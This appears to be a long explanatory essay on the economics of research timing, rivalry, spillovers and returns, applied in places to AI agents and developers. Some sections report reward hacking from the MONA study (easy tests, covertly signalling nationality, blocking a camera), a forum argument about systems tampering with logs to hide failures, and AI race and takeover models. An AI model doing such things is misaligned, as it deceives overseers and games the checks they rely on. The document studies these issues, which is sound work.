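| 300 or 100 | 650 | 636 |
| 400 or 0 | 1,150 | 1,091 |

A little uncertainty makes waiting slightly better than starting early, but more uncertainty makes starting early better again. A firm that starts early can sell a year sooner if the price turns out to be high, and loses only its first payment if the price turns out to be low. If the firm had to pay the whole 1,600 at the start, the delay would not favour starting early.

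In Bar-Ilan and Strange's 1996 model, uncertainty discourages investment when delays are short. If delays are long enough, the profit a firm requires before investing rises at first as uncertainty increases, then falls. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* finds the same pattern in a modified version of the model. In one case in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, uncertainty makes firms invest slightly earlier but build smaller plants.

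An agent may also have reason to pause its research while waiting for the results of earlier attempts. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, modelled a research race in which results arrive late. Investment declines for a while, stops and then resumes. The pauses disappear when the delay is short enough.

### Evidence from firms

The theory does well for investments that resemble the widget factory. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity with the prices at which firms should invest according to the theory, and found that the theory explained the timing and size of the investments well. But a mine can learn about copper prices without expanding, so these results don't show whether firms treat research differently.

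Studies of recessions give some indirect evidence that uncertainty gives firms a reason to continue research, since stopping would leave their technical questions unanswered. Bloom found in 2007 that research spending is more persistent than other investment and falls later in recessions. Bloom, however, attributed this pattern to adjustment costs, the costs of changing how much a firm spends, which make firms slow to change their research budgets, and slower still when uncertainty is high.

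Barlevy, also in 2007, noted that research spending falls only modestly in recessions and offered another explanation. When business is poor, firms give up less by using their resources for research. All three explanations predict that research will fall less than other investment at first, so we can't tell from recession data how much of the difference comes from the value of information. A better test would compare firms that are unsure whether a technology will work with firms that are unsure whether anyone will buy it.

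### What a short horizon does to an option

An agent may still benefit from waiting when its horizon is short. If the original widget firm counted only ten years of sales, including this year's, it would lose 248 by building now but could expect to gain 137 by waiting a year. If it counted seven years or fewer, it would never build the factory, even at the high price, so the option to wait would be worthless.

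The agent's time horizon matters especially for staged research, because the value of an early trial depends on what the agent would do if the trial succeeded. In the two-stage example, the second stage costs about 86 in present value, and the savings start in year five.

| Horizon | Value today of the savings if the idea works | Is the trial worthwhile? | Would the agent continue after a successful trial? |
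|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 69 | No | No |
| 14 years | 113 | No | Yes |
| 20 years | 164 | Yes | Yes |
| None | 311 | Yes | Yes |

The agent with ten years shouldn't pay anything for the trial, even though it would have the result after one year, because it wouldn't continue the research even if the trial succeeded. The agent with 14 years shouldn't pay for the trial either, though it would finish the research if someone else had already paid for a successful one. The trial is worth paying for only when the horizon is longer than about 16 years.

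## Research among rivals: leaks, imitation and races

In the last example, the agent with a 14-year horizon would finish the research only if someone else had already paid for a successful trial. Other agents can therefore make research cheaper, but they can also copy what an agent invents or invent it first. Leaks and copying reduce the incentive to do research, while a prize for the first inventor can lead to too much research too early.

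### What an inventor can keep

Appropriability is the share of an invention's benefit that its inventor can keep, and a spillover is a benefit that goes to someone else. Arrow argued that inventors often keep little, because an invention is information and any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost. Even an inventor who uses an invention without selling it reveals part of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Information is also hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

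Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. To reward the inventor fully, everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance would have to pay, and so would a second inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals. Arrow therefore expected firms to spend too little on research, especially on basic research, whose results serve mainly as a starting point for other research. Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959, arguing that basic research is often useful in industries where the firm that paid for it doesn't operate.

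Copying can shorten the time a firm profits from its research, even if the firm is patient. The earlier project costs 100 and brings savings worth 311 at a discount rate of 5%. If rivals match the new method after two years of use, and competition then removes the firm's advantage, the savings are worth only about 30. The firm would need to save about 67 a year, rather than 20, to break even.

Being copied hurts an agent only if it profits from being ahead of others. A brickmaker that only wants bricks for its own wall loses nothing when a neighbour copies its brick press.

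### How quickly rivals copy

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, collected data on the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. These figures include the cost of building plants and starting to market the product, so using someone else's idea can be expensive even if, as Arrow claimed, the information itself is cheap to reproduce.

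Patents often gave limited protection. In Mansfield's sample, rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 products with estimates, and at least doubled it for six. Firms said they would not have introduced about half of the patented products without patent protection, but most of those were drugs. Outside the drug industry, the share was below a quarter.

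Every product in the sample had reached the market, so we can't tell from the data how many ideas firms abandoned because they expected rivals to copy them.

Two larger surveys asked research managers how firms protect their inventions. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the Yale survey, which 650 people in 130 lines of business answered. They rated several methods from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective) for their industry as a whole. For the Carnegie Mellon survey, reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh contacted 3,240 laboratories in 1994 and received 1,478 responses. They asked each laboratory what percentage of its recent innovations each method had effectively protected.

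| Method | Yale rating, products | Yale rating, processes | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |

Respondents in both surveys rated lead time, the advantage of being first, above patents. Among the industries most heavily sampled in the Yale survey, drugs was the only one where a majority rated product patents above every other method. Levin and colleagues thought this was because it is easy to show that two molecules are identical, but hard to show that parts of two complicated machines work in the same way. Rivals can often "invent around" a patent by achieving the same result in a different way.

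Secrecy seems to have become more important for products between the surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared larger firms in 33 matching industries and found secrecy among the top two methods in none of them in the Yale survey but in 24 in their own. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. The percentages also give every innovation equal weight, but a patent on one very valuable product may be worth more to a firm than secrecy about ten minor ones.

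A firm's lead time lasts until a rival duplicates its product. In the Yale survey, managers' most common estimate for duplicating a major new product was one to three years, with or without a patent. For a typical unpatented product, it was six months to a year. In most industries, managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. They also rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, so a firm that stops doing research may find it harder to copy its rivals.

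If leaks discourage invention, industries with better protection should innovate more. Levin and colleagues reported that these industries did introduce new products and processes faster, but did not clearly spend more on research. One explanation they offered is that protection discourages research aimed at copying while encouraging research aimed at something new. They also pointed to the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, where firms made rapid progress by building on each other's work, which strong protection might have prevented. Leaks can therefore make later inventions less expensive to develop, even though they reduce the reward for the first one.

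### A race for one prize

Suppose that only the first inventor gets anything. Glenn Loury modelled this case in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). An agent's research succeeds at a constant rate of *h* per year, and its rivals succeed at a combined rate of *a*. If *h* is 0.2, an agent working alone would take five years on average to succeed. The prize is worth *V* when someone wins it, and the agent discounts future gains at a yearly rate of *r*.

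The chance that nobody has succeeded by year t is e^(−(h + a)t). If the race is still on, the agent's chance of winning in the next short interval, dt, is h × dt, and a prize won then is worth V × e^(−rt) today. Adding this up over all future dates gives the present value of taking part, before costs:

∫ hV × e^(−(h + a + r)t) dt = hV / (h + a + r)

The rivals' success rate lowers this value in the same way as the discount rate. If the prize is 100, h is 0.2 and r is 5%, the research is worth 80 to an agent with no rivals. One equally good rival reduces this to 44, the same as if the agent had no rivals and discounted at 25%. Four equally good rivals reduce it to 19.

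Competition can lead an agent to use its existing instruments instead of improving them. Suppose the agent could raise its success rate from 0.2 to 0.6 by first spending two years building better instruments. Without rivals, building them raises the value of its research from 80 to 84. With one rival, building them lowers the value from 44 to 43, because the rival may win during those two years. With four rivals, the value falls from 19 to 8.

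### Do rivals make an agent work harder?

More rivals can make a race worth less to an agent and still give it a reason to work harder. Loury found that each firm does less research as the number of firms grows. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), reached the opposite result by assuming that firms pay as they go and stop when someone wins, instead of paying the whole cost at the start as in Loury's model.

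This example uses the same prize and discount rate as before. The cost of research rises with the square of the success rate, and is set so that a firm with no rivals chooses a success rate of 0.20 in both versions.

| Number of firms | Rate each chooses if it pays at the start | Rate each chooses if it pays as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
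| 10 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

In Loury's model, a firm pays for its research at the start and loses that money if a rival wins first, so each rival after the first makes it more cautious. The first rival has the opposite effect because a firm on its own has little reason to hurry. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays as it goes and stops when a rival wins, so more rivals reduce its chance of getting the prize but also shorten the time it has to pay. An agent that must build a laboratory before it can start is closer to Loury's case, and one that rents computers by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's.

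In either case, the invention arrives sooner with more firms. When the firms pay at the start, the average wait falls from five years with one firm to two years with two and about eight months with ten. But their combined gain after costs also falls, from 72 with one firm to 66 with two and 53 with ten, because there is only one prize and every firm pays for its own attempt.

Spillovers can reverse this judgement. Suppose the invention is worth 300 to society, but the winner still gets only 100. After research costs, society gains 232 with one firm, 248 with two and 246 with ten. Some racing is useful here because a single firm would do too little research.

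### Inventing too early

A race can also bring an invention forward to a date when it is barely worth its cost. Levin and colleagues credit Yoram Barzel's *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) with first emphasising this kind of problem in innovation.

Suppose an invention will bring in 10 a year forever, starting on the day someone makes it. Developing it would cost 400 today, but the cost falls continuously at 5% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the income is worth 200 on the day of the invention. An agent with no rivals should wait about 28 years, until the cost has fallen to 100. At that point, waiting another year would save about 5 through the lower cost and 5 through paying later, which just offsets the lost income of 10.

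If the first inventor gets all the income, no firm can safely wait that long. Each can profit by inventing slightly earlier than its rivals, so the date gets earlier until it reaches about year 14, when the invention costs 200 and brings no profit. Racing eliminates a gain that would have been worth 25 today. The example assumes that costs fall without any of the firms doing research, so it fits firms waiting for cheaper computers better than firms that must make the improvements themselves.

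Cohen and colleagues suspected that companies also race wastefully for patents. In industries such as electronics, where one product may use many patented inventions, companies collect patents partly to strengthen their position in negotiations, and each feels it has to keep up with the others. The researchers' survey couldn't show how much this race distorts research or whether it keeps new firms out.

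### When one agent is already ahead

In Arrow's comparison, a monopolist gained only 11 a year from an invention that would earn an independent inventor 20. But Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent in the monopolist's industry. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), asked what happens when a newcomer can get the invention instead.

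With the same figures, a newcomer that can make each unit for 8 would charge just under the monopolist's cost of 10. It would sell 10 units and earn about 20 a year, leaving the monopolist with nothing. If the monopolist gets the invention first, it earns 36 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to that much a year for the invention, compared with 20 for the newcomer. Gilbert and Newbery found that a monopolist might even patent an invention and leave it unused to keep others out.

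The result depends on the leader being able to secure the invention by spending more. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the leader may spend less than a challenger when the date of success is uncertain and the invention would make the old product worthless. The leader earns money while the race continues, so it has less reason to end the race.

### Races between AI developers

Bostrom remarked that a singleton would lack arms-race reasons to develop technology. This fits these models, since an agent with no rivals can take the time to build better instruments or wait for costs to fall. He also noted that an agent may gain little from expanding if competitors have already taken the available resources. He thought uncertainty about powerful rivals complicated the case for instrumental convergence in ways nobody yet fully understood.

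Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

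Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. To win, the other team must choose a safety level below s − d, where s is the leader's level. Winning is worth at most s − d to that team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. It will stay behind as long as s is no more than d/e. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 can therefore choose a safety level of at most 20% without being overtaken if enmity is 1, 50% if enmity is 0.4, and 100% if enmity is 0.2 or less.

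Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI suggests that competition can encourage one kind of research and discourage another. Teams hurry to build the AI but neglect safety work that would slow them down. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

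Later models qualify the case for slowing such races. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled teams that choose repeatedly between careful development and faster, riskier development. In short races, the teams' interests conflicted with everyone's only at intermediate levels of risk. At low risk, speed was better for everyone, and at high risk, teams chose to be careful without regulation. All these results depend on payoffs the modellers chose, so we can't use them to judge how dangerous a real race is.

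Lead time in AI appears to be short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If customers switched as soon as an open model caught up, a developer that spent 100 on research would have to earn 25 a month from it over those four months to break even. This is probably too pessimistic, since customers also pay for service and reliability, and the developer can use the research in its next model. The estimate also doesn't separate catching up by copying from catching up by independent research.

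One way to copy a model's abilities is to train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues did this with answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the resulting models, but the models had barely improved on tasks that ChatGPT's answers didn't cover well.

Distillation has worked better for mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on output from its larger R1 model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%. But DeepSeek was copying its own model, and a rival may have less access to the original's reasoning.

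### Shared goals, copying and binding agreements

Rivals reduce the value of research in Loury's formula because the agent gets nothing when someone else wins. If agents partly share goals, a rival's success is worth some fraction k of the prize to the agent, and the value of the research becomes:

(h + ka) × V / (h + a + r)

With one equal rival and the earlier figures, this is 44 when k is 0, 67 when k is a half, and 89 when k is 1. An agent that fully shares its rival's goal is therefore better off with the rival, since the research was worth only 80 to it without one. It also has less reason to hurry, because extra effort makes the invention arrive sooner but gains the agent nothing from beating its rival.

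Copying also becomes an advantage. Three agents that want the same thing and use each other's inventions are in the same position as the earlier agent with three uses for one invention, so they should invest together in a project that a single use wouldn't justify. If each cared only about its own savings, none would invest in the project alone, and each would prefer to copy the result after the others had invested.

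Agents with different goals might instead agree to slow down. Suppose the two firms that pay at the start could bind themselves to the success rates that maximize their combined gain. Each would choose 0.13 instead of 0.25, and that gain would rise from 66 to 77. But a promise alone would not be enough, because if one firm kept to 0.13, the other could raise its gain from about 39 to 46 by secretly increasing its rate to 0.25.

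Bostrom suggested that advanced agents could make such promises credible by making it a final goal to keep their commitments and letting others verify the change. This would let them enforce agreements among themselves, but only if the verification were reliable, since an agent that could fake the change would have the same reason to cheat as the firm.

An agreement that helps the firms may still harm everyone else. If the invention is worth 300 to society but only 100 to the winner, the slower pace cuts society's gain from 248 to 245, even though the two firms are better off.

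## How a short-horizon agent can still do long-horizon research

In most of the examples so far, the agent that pays for the research also waits for the results. A short horizon matters less if one agent can pay and another can wait. An owner can sell an unfinished project to someone more patient, and an employer can pay a chemist every month to work on a drug that won't reach the market for ten years. Some AI researchers think AI systems could do long research projects in much the same way, without caring about the distant results.

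### Why an impatient owner may fund slow research

The economist Irving Fisher argued in *The Theory of Interest* (1930) that owners who can borrow and lend at the market interest rate should all choose the same projects, however patient they are. Jack Hirshleifer developed the argument in *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision* (1958). Economists call the result Fisher's separation theorem because it separates the choice of projects from the choice of when to spend the gains.

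The earlier project costs 50 today and brings in 100 in ten years. An agent with a discount rate of 30% should turn it down if it has to wait for the money. But if the market rate is 5%, a lender will pay the agent 61 today in return for the 100 in year ten. The table compares this agent with a patient one whose discount rate is 1%. Each starts with 50.

| Owner | Without the project | With the project |
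|---|---|---|
| Impatient (30%) | Spends 50 now | Spends 61 now |
| Patient (1%) | Lends 50 and spends 81 in year ten | Spends 100 in year ten |

Both should fund the research, and they differ only in when they spend the money. By the same rule, a patient owner should sometimes not invest. If the project brought in only 75, the patient owner should lend the 50 instead, because lending it would bring in 81 by year ten. This is true even though the owner would value the 75 at 68 today, which is more than the project's cost.

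Selling also helps an owner whose horizon ends before the research does. An owner who looks only two years ahead can pay the 50, wait two years and sell the project for about 68. The buyer can do the same two years later. Five such owners in turn could complete the project, as long as each expects to find a buyer.

### Why research is hard to finance

The theorem assumes that everyone can borrow and lend at the same rate, that lenders know what a project is worth, and that they can collect what the owner promised. These assumptions often fail. The theorem also assumes that money can buy what the owner wants, which is true for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday, because it could sell a research project and spend the money on wire.

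The owner's patience matters again when borrowing costs more than lending earns, a case Hirshleifer considered. Suppose lenders earn 5% but borrowers pay 10%. The impatient owner can now raise only 39 against the future 100, which is less than the research costs, and should turn the project down. The patient owner doesn't need to borrow and should still fund it.

Research makes this gap wider. As Arrow argued, an inventor who shows an idea to buyers may give it away. But if inventors keep the details secret, lenders can't tell which projects are good. If half of all proposed projects are worthless, lenders will offer at most 31 for a project they would value at 61 if they knew it was good, so its owner can't borrow enough to cover its cost.

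Bronwyn Hall and Josh Lerner reviewed the evidence in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (2010). They noted that half or more of research spending usually goes on the wages of scientists and engineers. Much of what this money buys is knowledge in employees' heads, which a bank can't seize and resell as it could a building. They concluded that small and new innovative firms pay a high price for outside money, and that venture capital only partly solves the problem. The evidence for large firms was mixed, though they also seemed to prefer funding research with their own cash.

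Fisher's result therefore describes a large company with cash better than it describes an inventor with only an idea. Even in a large company, the managers who choose projects may have shorter horizons than the owners.

### Research as a series of short tasks

Even an AI system with nothing to sell can work on a project that someone else has chosen. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI systems could do even very advanced research as a collection of services, each with a limited task. One of his examples was Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Greater intelligence wouldn't give it one. Looking for better technology or more computers during the task would only waste resources, and developers can train a system not to do so.

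Developing a better translation system is a separate task with its own budget and deadline, and other systems can do it. Drexler applied this reasoning to Bostrom's technological perfection. Competition drives the world economy as a whole to improve its technology. But the work consists of many loosely connected research tasks, each limited in scope and duration, so no single agent has to want better technology in general.

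Drexler argued that nobody does biomedical research as a single task, in reply to some researchers' worry that an AI system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Some people develop techniques, run experiments or model cells, while others allocate money, review proposals or treat patients. Different AI systems could take over many of these jobs while people continued to approve experiments and treatments.

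He expected people to keep the strategic decisions as well. A ten-year research plan leaves them time to think, whereas a missile defence system may have to act faster than a person can. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer them a list of excellent options.

Drexler explains how short tasks can add up to long research, but someone still has to choose tasks that fit together. In 2019, he expected fundamental AI innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He also warned that the same AI services could help people build agents with broad, long-term goals, which his approach is meant to make unnecessary.

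### Would short-term systems be good enough?

In an essay on an AI safety forum, two computer scientists argued that systems with short-term goals could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI. They called a goal short-term if people can judge its product, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, on its own merits. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident about a strategy until the company has tried it.

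The essay expressed doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Better models improve weather forecasts a lot over a few days but very little over several months, and the essay suggested that business and politics are similar. Long tasks are also harder to train for, because if each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

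Several readers disputed the comparison with weather. One pointed out that technology can keep accumulating for a very long time, so a planner might gain a lasting advantage even if daily events are unpredictable. Another thought that a modest advantage, equivalent to perhaps 50% more computing power, could make most people choose systems with long-term goals.

An AI alignment researcher raised a different problem, with how companies would train their short-term systems. Suppose a company wants a system to write good software. It can reward code that reviewers approve of, or it can run the code and reward good results. Running the code is more informative, especially once the system is a better programmer than the reviewers. But rewarding good results also rewards the system for hiding bad ones, for example by altering logs or faking user reports.

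The company may discover the tampering months later and train the system to avoid it. The system might become honest, or learn to look further ahead and avoid only the tampering that the company will eventually notice. In the researcher's example, 95% of systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and don't take these short-term opportunities. A company that rejects every system it catches will be left with the 5%. The researcher's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that this general kind of tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same methods.

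One of the essay's authors replied that companies have good reason to prevent this, because an AI system that deceives its employer is as costly as a dishonest employee. This argument is most convincing when the company can see the damage and has to pay for it.

### Rewarding foresight without waiting for results

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a way to reward each step of a task without using its later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, called the method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action with the highest total of present and expected future rewards. Under MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest value of:

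immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The trained system gives no weight to later rewards, as if its discount factor were 0.

The brick press shows how this could lead to research. A system that counts only today's bricks will never spend a day designing the press, because it could make 10 bricks by hand instead. But spending 20 days on the design yields 400 more bricks by day 100 than handwork does, or 20 for each day of design. If an overseer predicts this and rewards each day of design as much as 20 bricks, the system will design the press. The approval works like the price a patient buyer pays an impatient owner.

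Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing software.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its rewards depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.
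- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the new version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing some applicants more negatively. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
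- **Pushing boxes.** A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the task when a box went in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In each case, ordinary training taught the system to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. MONA removed that incentive without giving the overseer extra information or requiring it to detect the trick. But a system trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and none of the three tasks involved research, so the results support the method's basic logic more than its use on a project lasting years.

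### The cost of relying on an overseer

A system trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. This could be a serious loss in research, where some of the best ideas look unpromising at first. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

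Using results to improve the approval can bring the hacking back. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of a model finish the task, then checking the copy's decision. The model in training learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. In research, an overseer can therefore use an experiment's results to judge what to do next, but shouldn't use them to reward the decision to run the experiment.

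An overseer who can't judge a research plan alone could ask a team of experts or set up a prediction market, where people bet on whether the plan will work. But traders might correctly predict that a plan will earn a high reward without mentioning that it relies on cheating.

Learning to imitate an overseer's approval may also be difficult. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original data for a version of the box task. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a model trained to predict it. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so short training may explain much of the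 failure.

### Does alignment research need long-term goals?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Carlsmith thought that in many cases AI systems wouldn't need long-term goals to help with it. A system can look for bugs, run a short experiment, test a security measure or write a paper, and people can reward it soon afterwards.

He argued that this can work even for a long plan that people couldn't devise themselves. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but don't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time, and its only goal is the reward you give it for each suggestion. If you can recognise a good step when you see it, the system's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars, even though its own goal doesn't extend a year ahead.

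Whether a short-horizon agent can do long-horizon research depends on how well you can judge each step. If a plan has 100 steps, you judge each one correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan, then the plan has about a 37% chance of success. The chance is higher if you can notice and correct mistakes, as researchers often can. Carlsmith noted that if the agent can persuade you to reward bad plans, you should expect plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed to help AI systems take over.

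He listed four remaining reasons for pessimism. Some safety work might be too hard for people even to check. Developers might be unable to give a system only short-term goals. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. And systems trained directly on long-term goals might work better, which would tempt companies to build them.

Carlsmith thought people might build such systems anyway, since they want things like a profitable company next year. Even training a model to be harmless can encourage it to care about the distant future, because developers want it to refuse to help with a bomb whether the bomb would go off today or in ten years.

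### Who starts the research?

A short-horizon system can do long research even if it has no reason of its own to start. Suppose the overseer stops approving work on the brick press after ten days. A system trained with MONA will go back to making bricks by hand. An agent that wants as many bricks as possible by day 100 would carry on, because it would lose 100 bricks by spending another ten days on design but gain 400.

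People could also let an AI system choose research projects, and reward it for proposals that they expect to be valuable in 20 years. It would then start long ones, but only because the people rewarding it cared about the results. To predict which projects it will start, we need to know their time horizon as well as its own.

A short-horizon agent that acts for itself can have a reason to start a long research project if it can sell the project before its horizon ends, as the owner who looked two years ahead could. A singleton, Bostrom's term for an agent without serious rivals, might not be able to sell. If it already controls nearly all the world's resources, nobody has much to offer it for the project, so whether the research is worthwhile depends on the singleton's own horizon and discount rate.

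## Measured returns to research and how long they take

Many of the examples so far use an invented project that costs 100, takes five years and then saves 20 a year. Economists have tried to measure the real figures. The private return is the yearly yield of research to whoever paid for it, and the social return is the yearly yield to everyone, including the payer. If a project costs 100 and brings its owner 20 a year, its private return is 20%. If customers and rivals gain another 30 a year from it, its social return is 50%.

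### Comparing companies

One method is to compare firms that have done a lot of research with firms that have done less. *Innovation Policies* (Van Reenen, 2022) describes the usual calculation. Economists first turn each firm's past spending into a stock of research, which grows with new spending and shrinks as old research loses value. A firm that spends 10 a year and loses 15% of its stock each year eventually has a stock of about 67.

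Economists then estimate how much output rises when this stock grows and the firm's labour and equipment stay the same. Suppose a 1% larger stock goes with 0.1% more output, and the stock is worth 40% of a year's output. The extra research costs 0.4% of a year's output and adds 0.1% of a year's output every year, a return of 25%.

Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2010) reviewed estimates of this kind in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*. They concluded that private returns are somewhat higher than the returns on ordinary capital, and most likely between 20% and 30%. They found that social returns are higher still, but the estimates vary between studies and are often imprecise.

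These comparisons don't show that research caused the extra output. A fast-growing firm may spend more on research because it can afford to, and a promising new technology may raise both research and sales at many firms.

The results also depend on how fast research loses its value. Hall (2005) estimated this for US manufacturers from 1974 to 2003. Estimates based on firms' output put the loss near zero, while those based on market value put it at 20% to 40% a year. If research yields 25% a year before this loss, a firm earns 25% when the research keeps its value, but loses 5% when the value falls by 30% a year. The estimates may differ because an idea can keep working long after rivals have competed away the profit from it.

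In 2013, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used changes in US federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms, to better isolate the effect of research. They also distinguished between firms that used similar technology, which could learn from each other's research, and firms that sold similar products, which could lose customers because of a rival's research. They estimated a private return of 21% and a social return of 55%.

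Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and found that the social return to additional research had risen from about three times the private return to about four times. Even these estimates leave out some benefits, because researchers have to decide in advance which firms could benefit from which research. The estimates don't count university research or inventions that build on a discovery decades later.

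### Counting the gains from one invention

Another method is to compare the total cost of developing an invention with its benefits. Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in 1958 and found that each dollar of research yielded about $7 in benefits at a discount rate of 10%. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) reports that later studies of 37 industrial innovations found a median social return of 71%.

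Case studies can trace benefits to a particular piece of research, but economists rarely study failures. Hybrid corn research returned $7 per dollar, but if it were the only success among five equally expensive projects, the five together would have returned $1.40 per dollar. But case studies also tend to leave out inventions such as electricity, whose uses are too varied to count. Jones and Summers are therefore unsure whether case studies overstate or understate the average return.

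### A calculation for the whole economy

Jones and Summers compared all US research spending with all growth in income per person, so they did not have to choose which projects to measure. Suppose the country did no research for one year and then resumed the postponed projects. It would save a year's research spending but reach every later level of income a year late.

The US spends about 2.7% of its yearly income on research, and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If research produces all of that growth, skipping one year of research would save $2.70 for every $100 of income but leave income about $1.80 lower every year afterward. At a 5% discount rate, that permanent loss is worth $1.80/0.05, or $36, today. Each dollar of research therefore yields $36/$2.70, or about $13.30, in benefits. The yearly social return is 1.8/2.7, or about 67%.

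This calculation includes the cost of failed and duplicated projects, and it counts spillovers between US firms without having to trace them. But it assumes that research produces all of the growth and that the benefits start immediately. Jones and Summers recalculated the result for several delays:

| Delay before benefits start | Benefit per dollar | Yearly social return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.30 | 67% |
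| 3 years | $11.50 | 29% |
| 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| 10 years | $8.10 | 16% |
| 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |

The middle estimate of the delay before research pays off is 6.5 years. It averages assumed delays of three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research, weighted by each category's share of US spending. With a 6.5-year delay, research is an excellent investment for a country that discounts future returns at 5% a year, but not for one that discounts them at 25%.

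### Changes in government funding

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the calculation for the whole economy can't show whether government research is better or worse than other research. Studies of single government programmes can measure effects more carefully, but those programmes may not be typical.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied government research as a whole. They read the history of every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They excluded nearly a fifth of the changes because the state of the economy might have influenced them. Using data from 1948 to 2021, they then tracked business productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain, for 15 years after each remaining change.

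After an increase in nondefence research funding, productivity stayed about the same for several years and then rose gradually. When the increase made the government's stock of research 1% larger at its peak, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research raised productivity in the long run, perhaps because so much of it is secret or because it takes longer than 15 years to have an effect.

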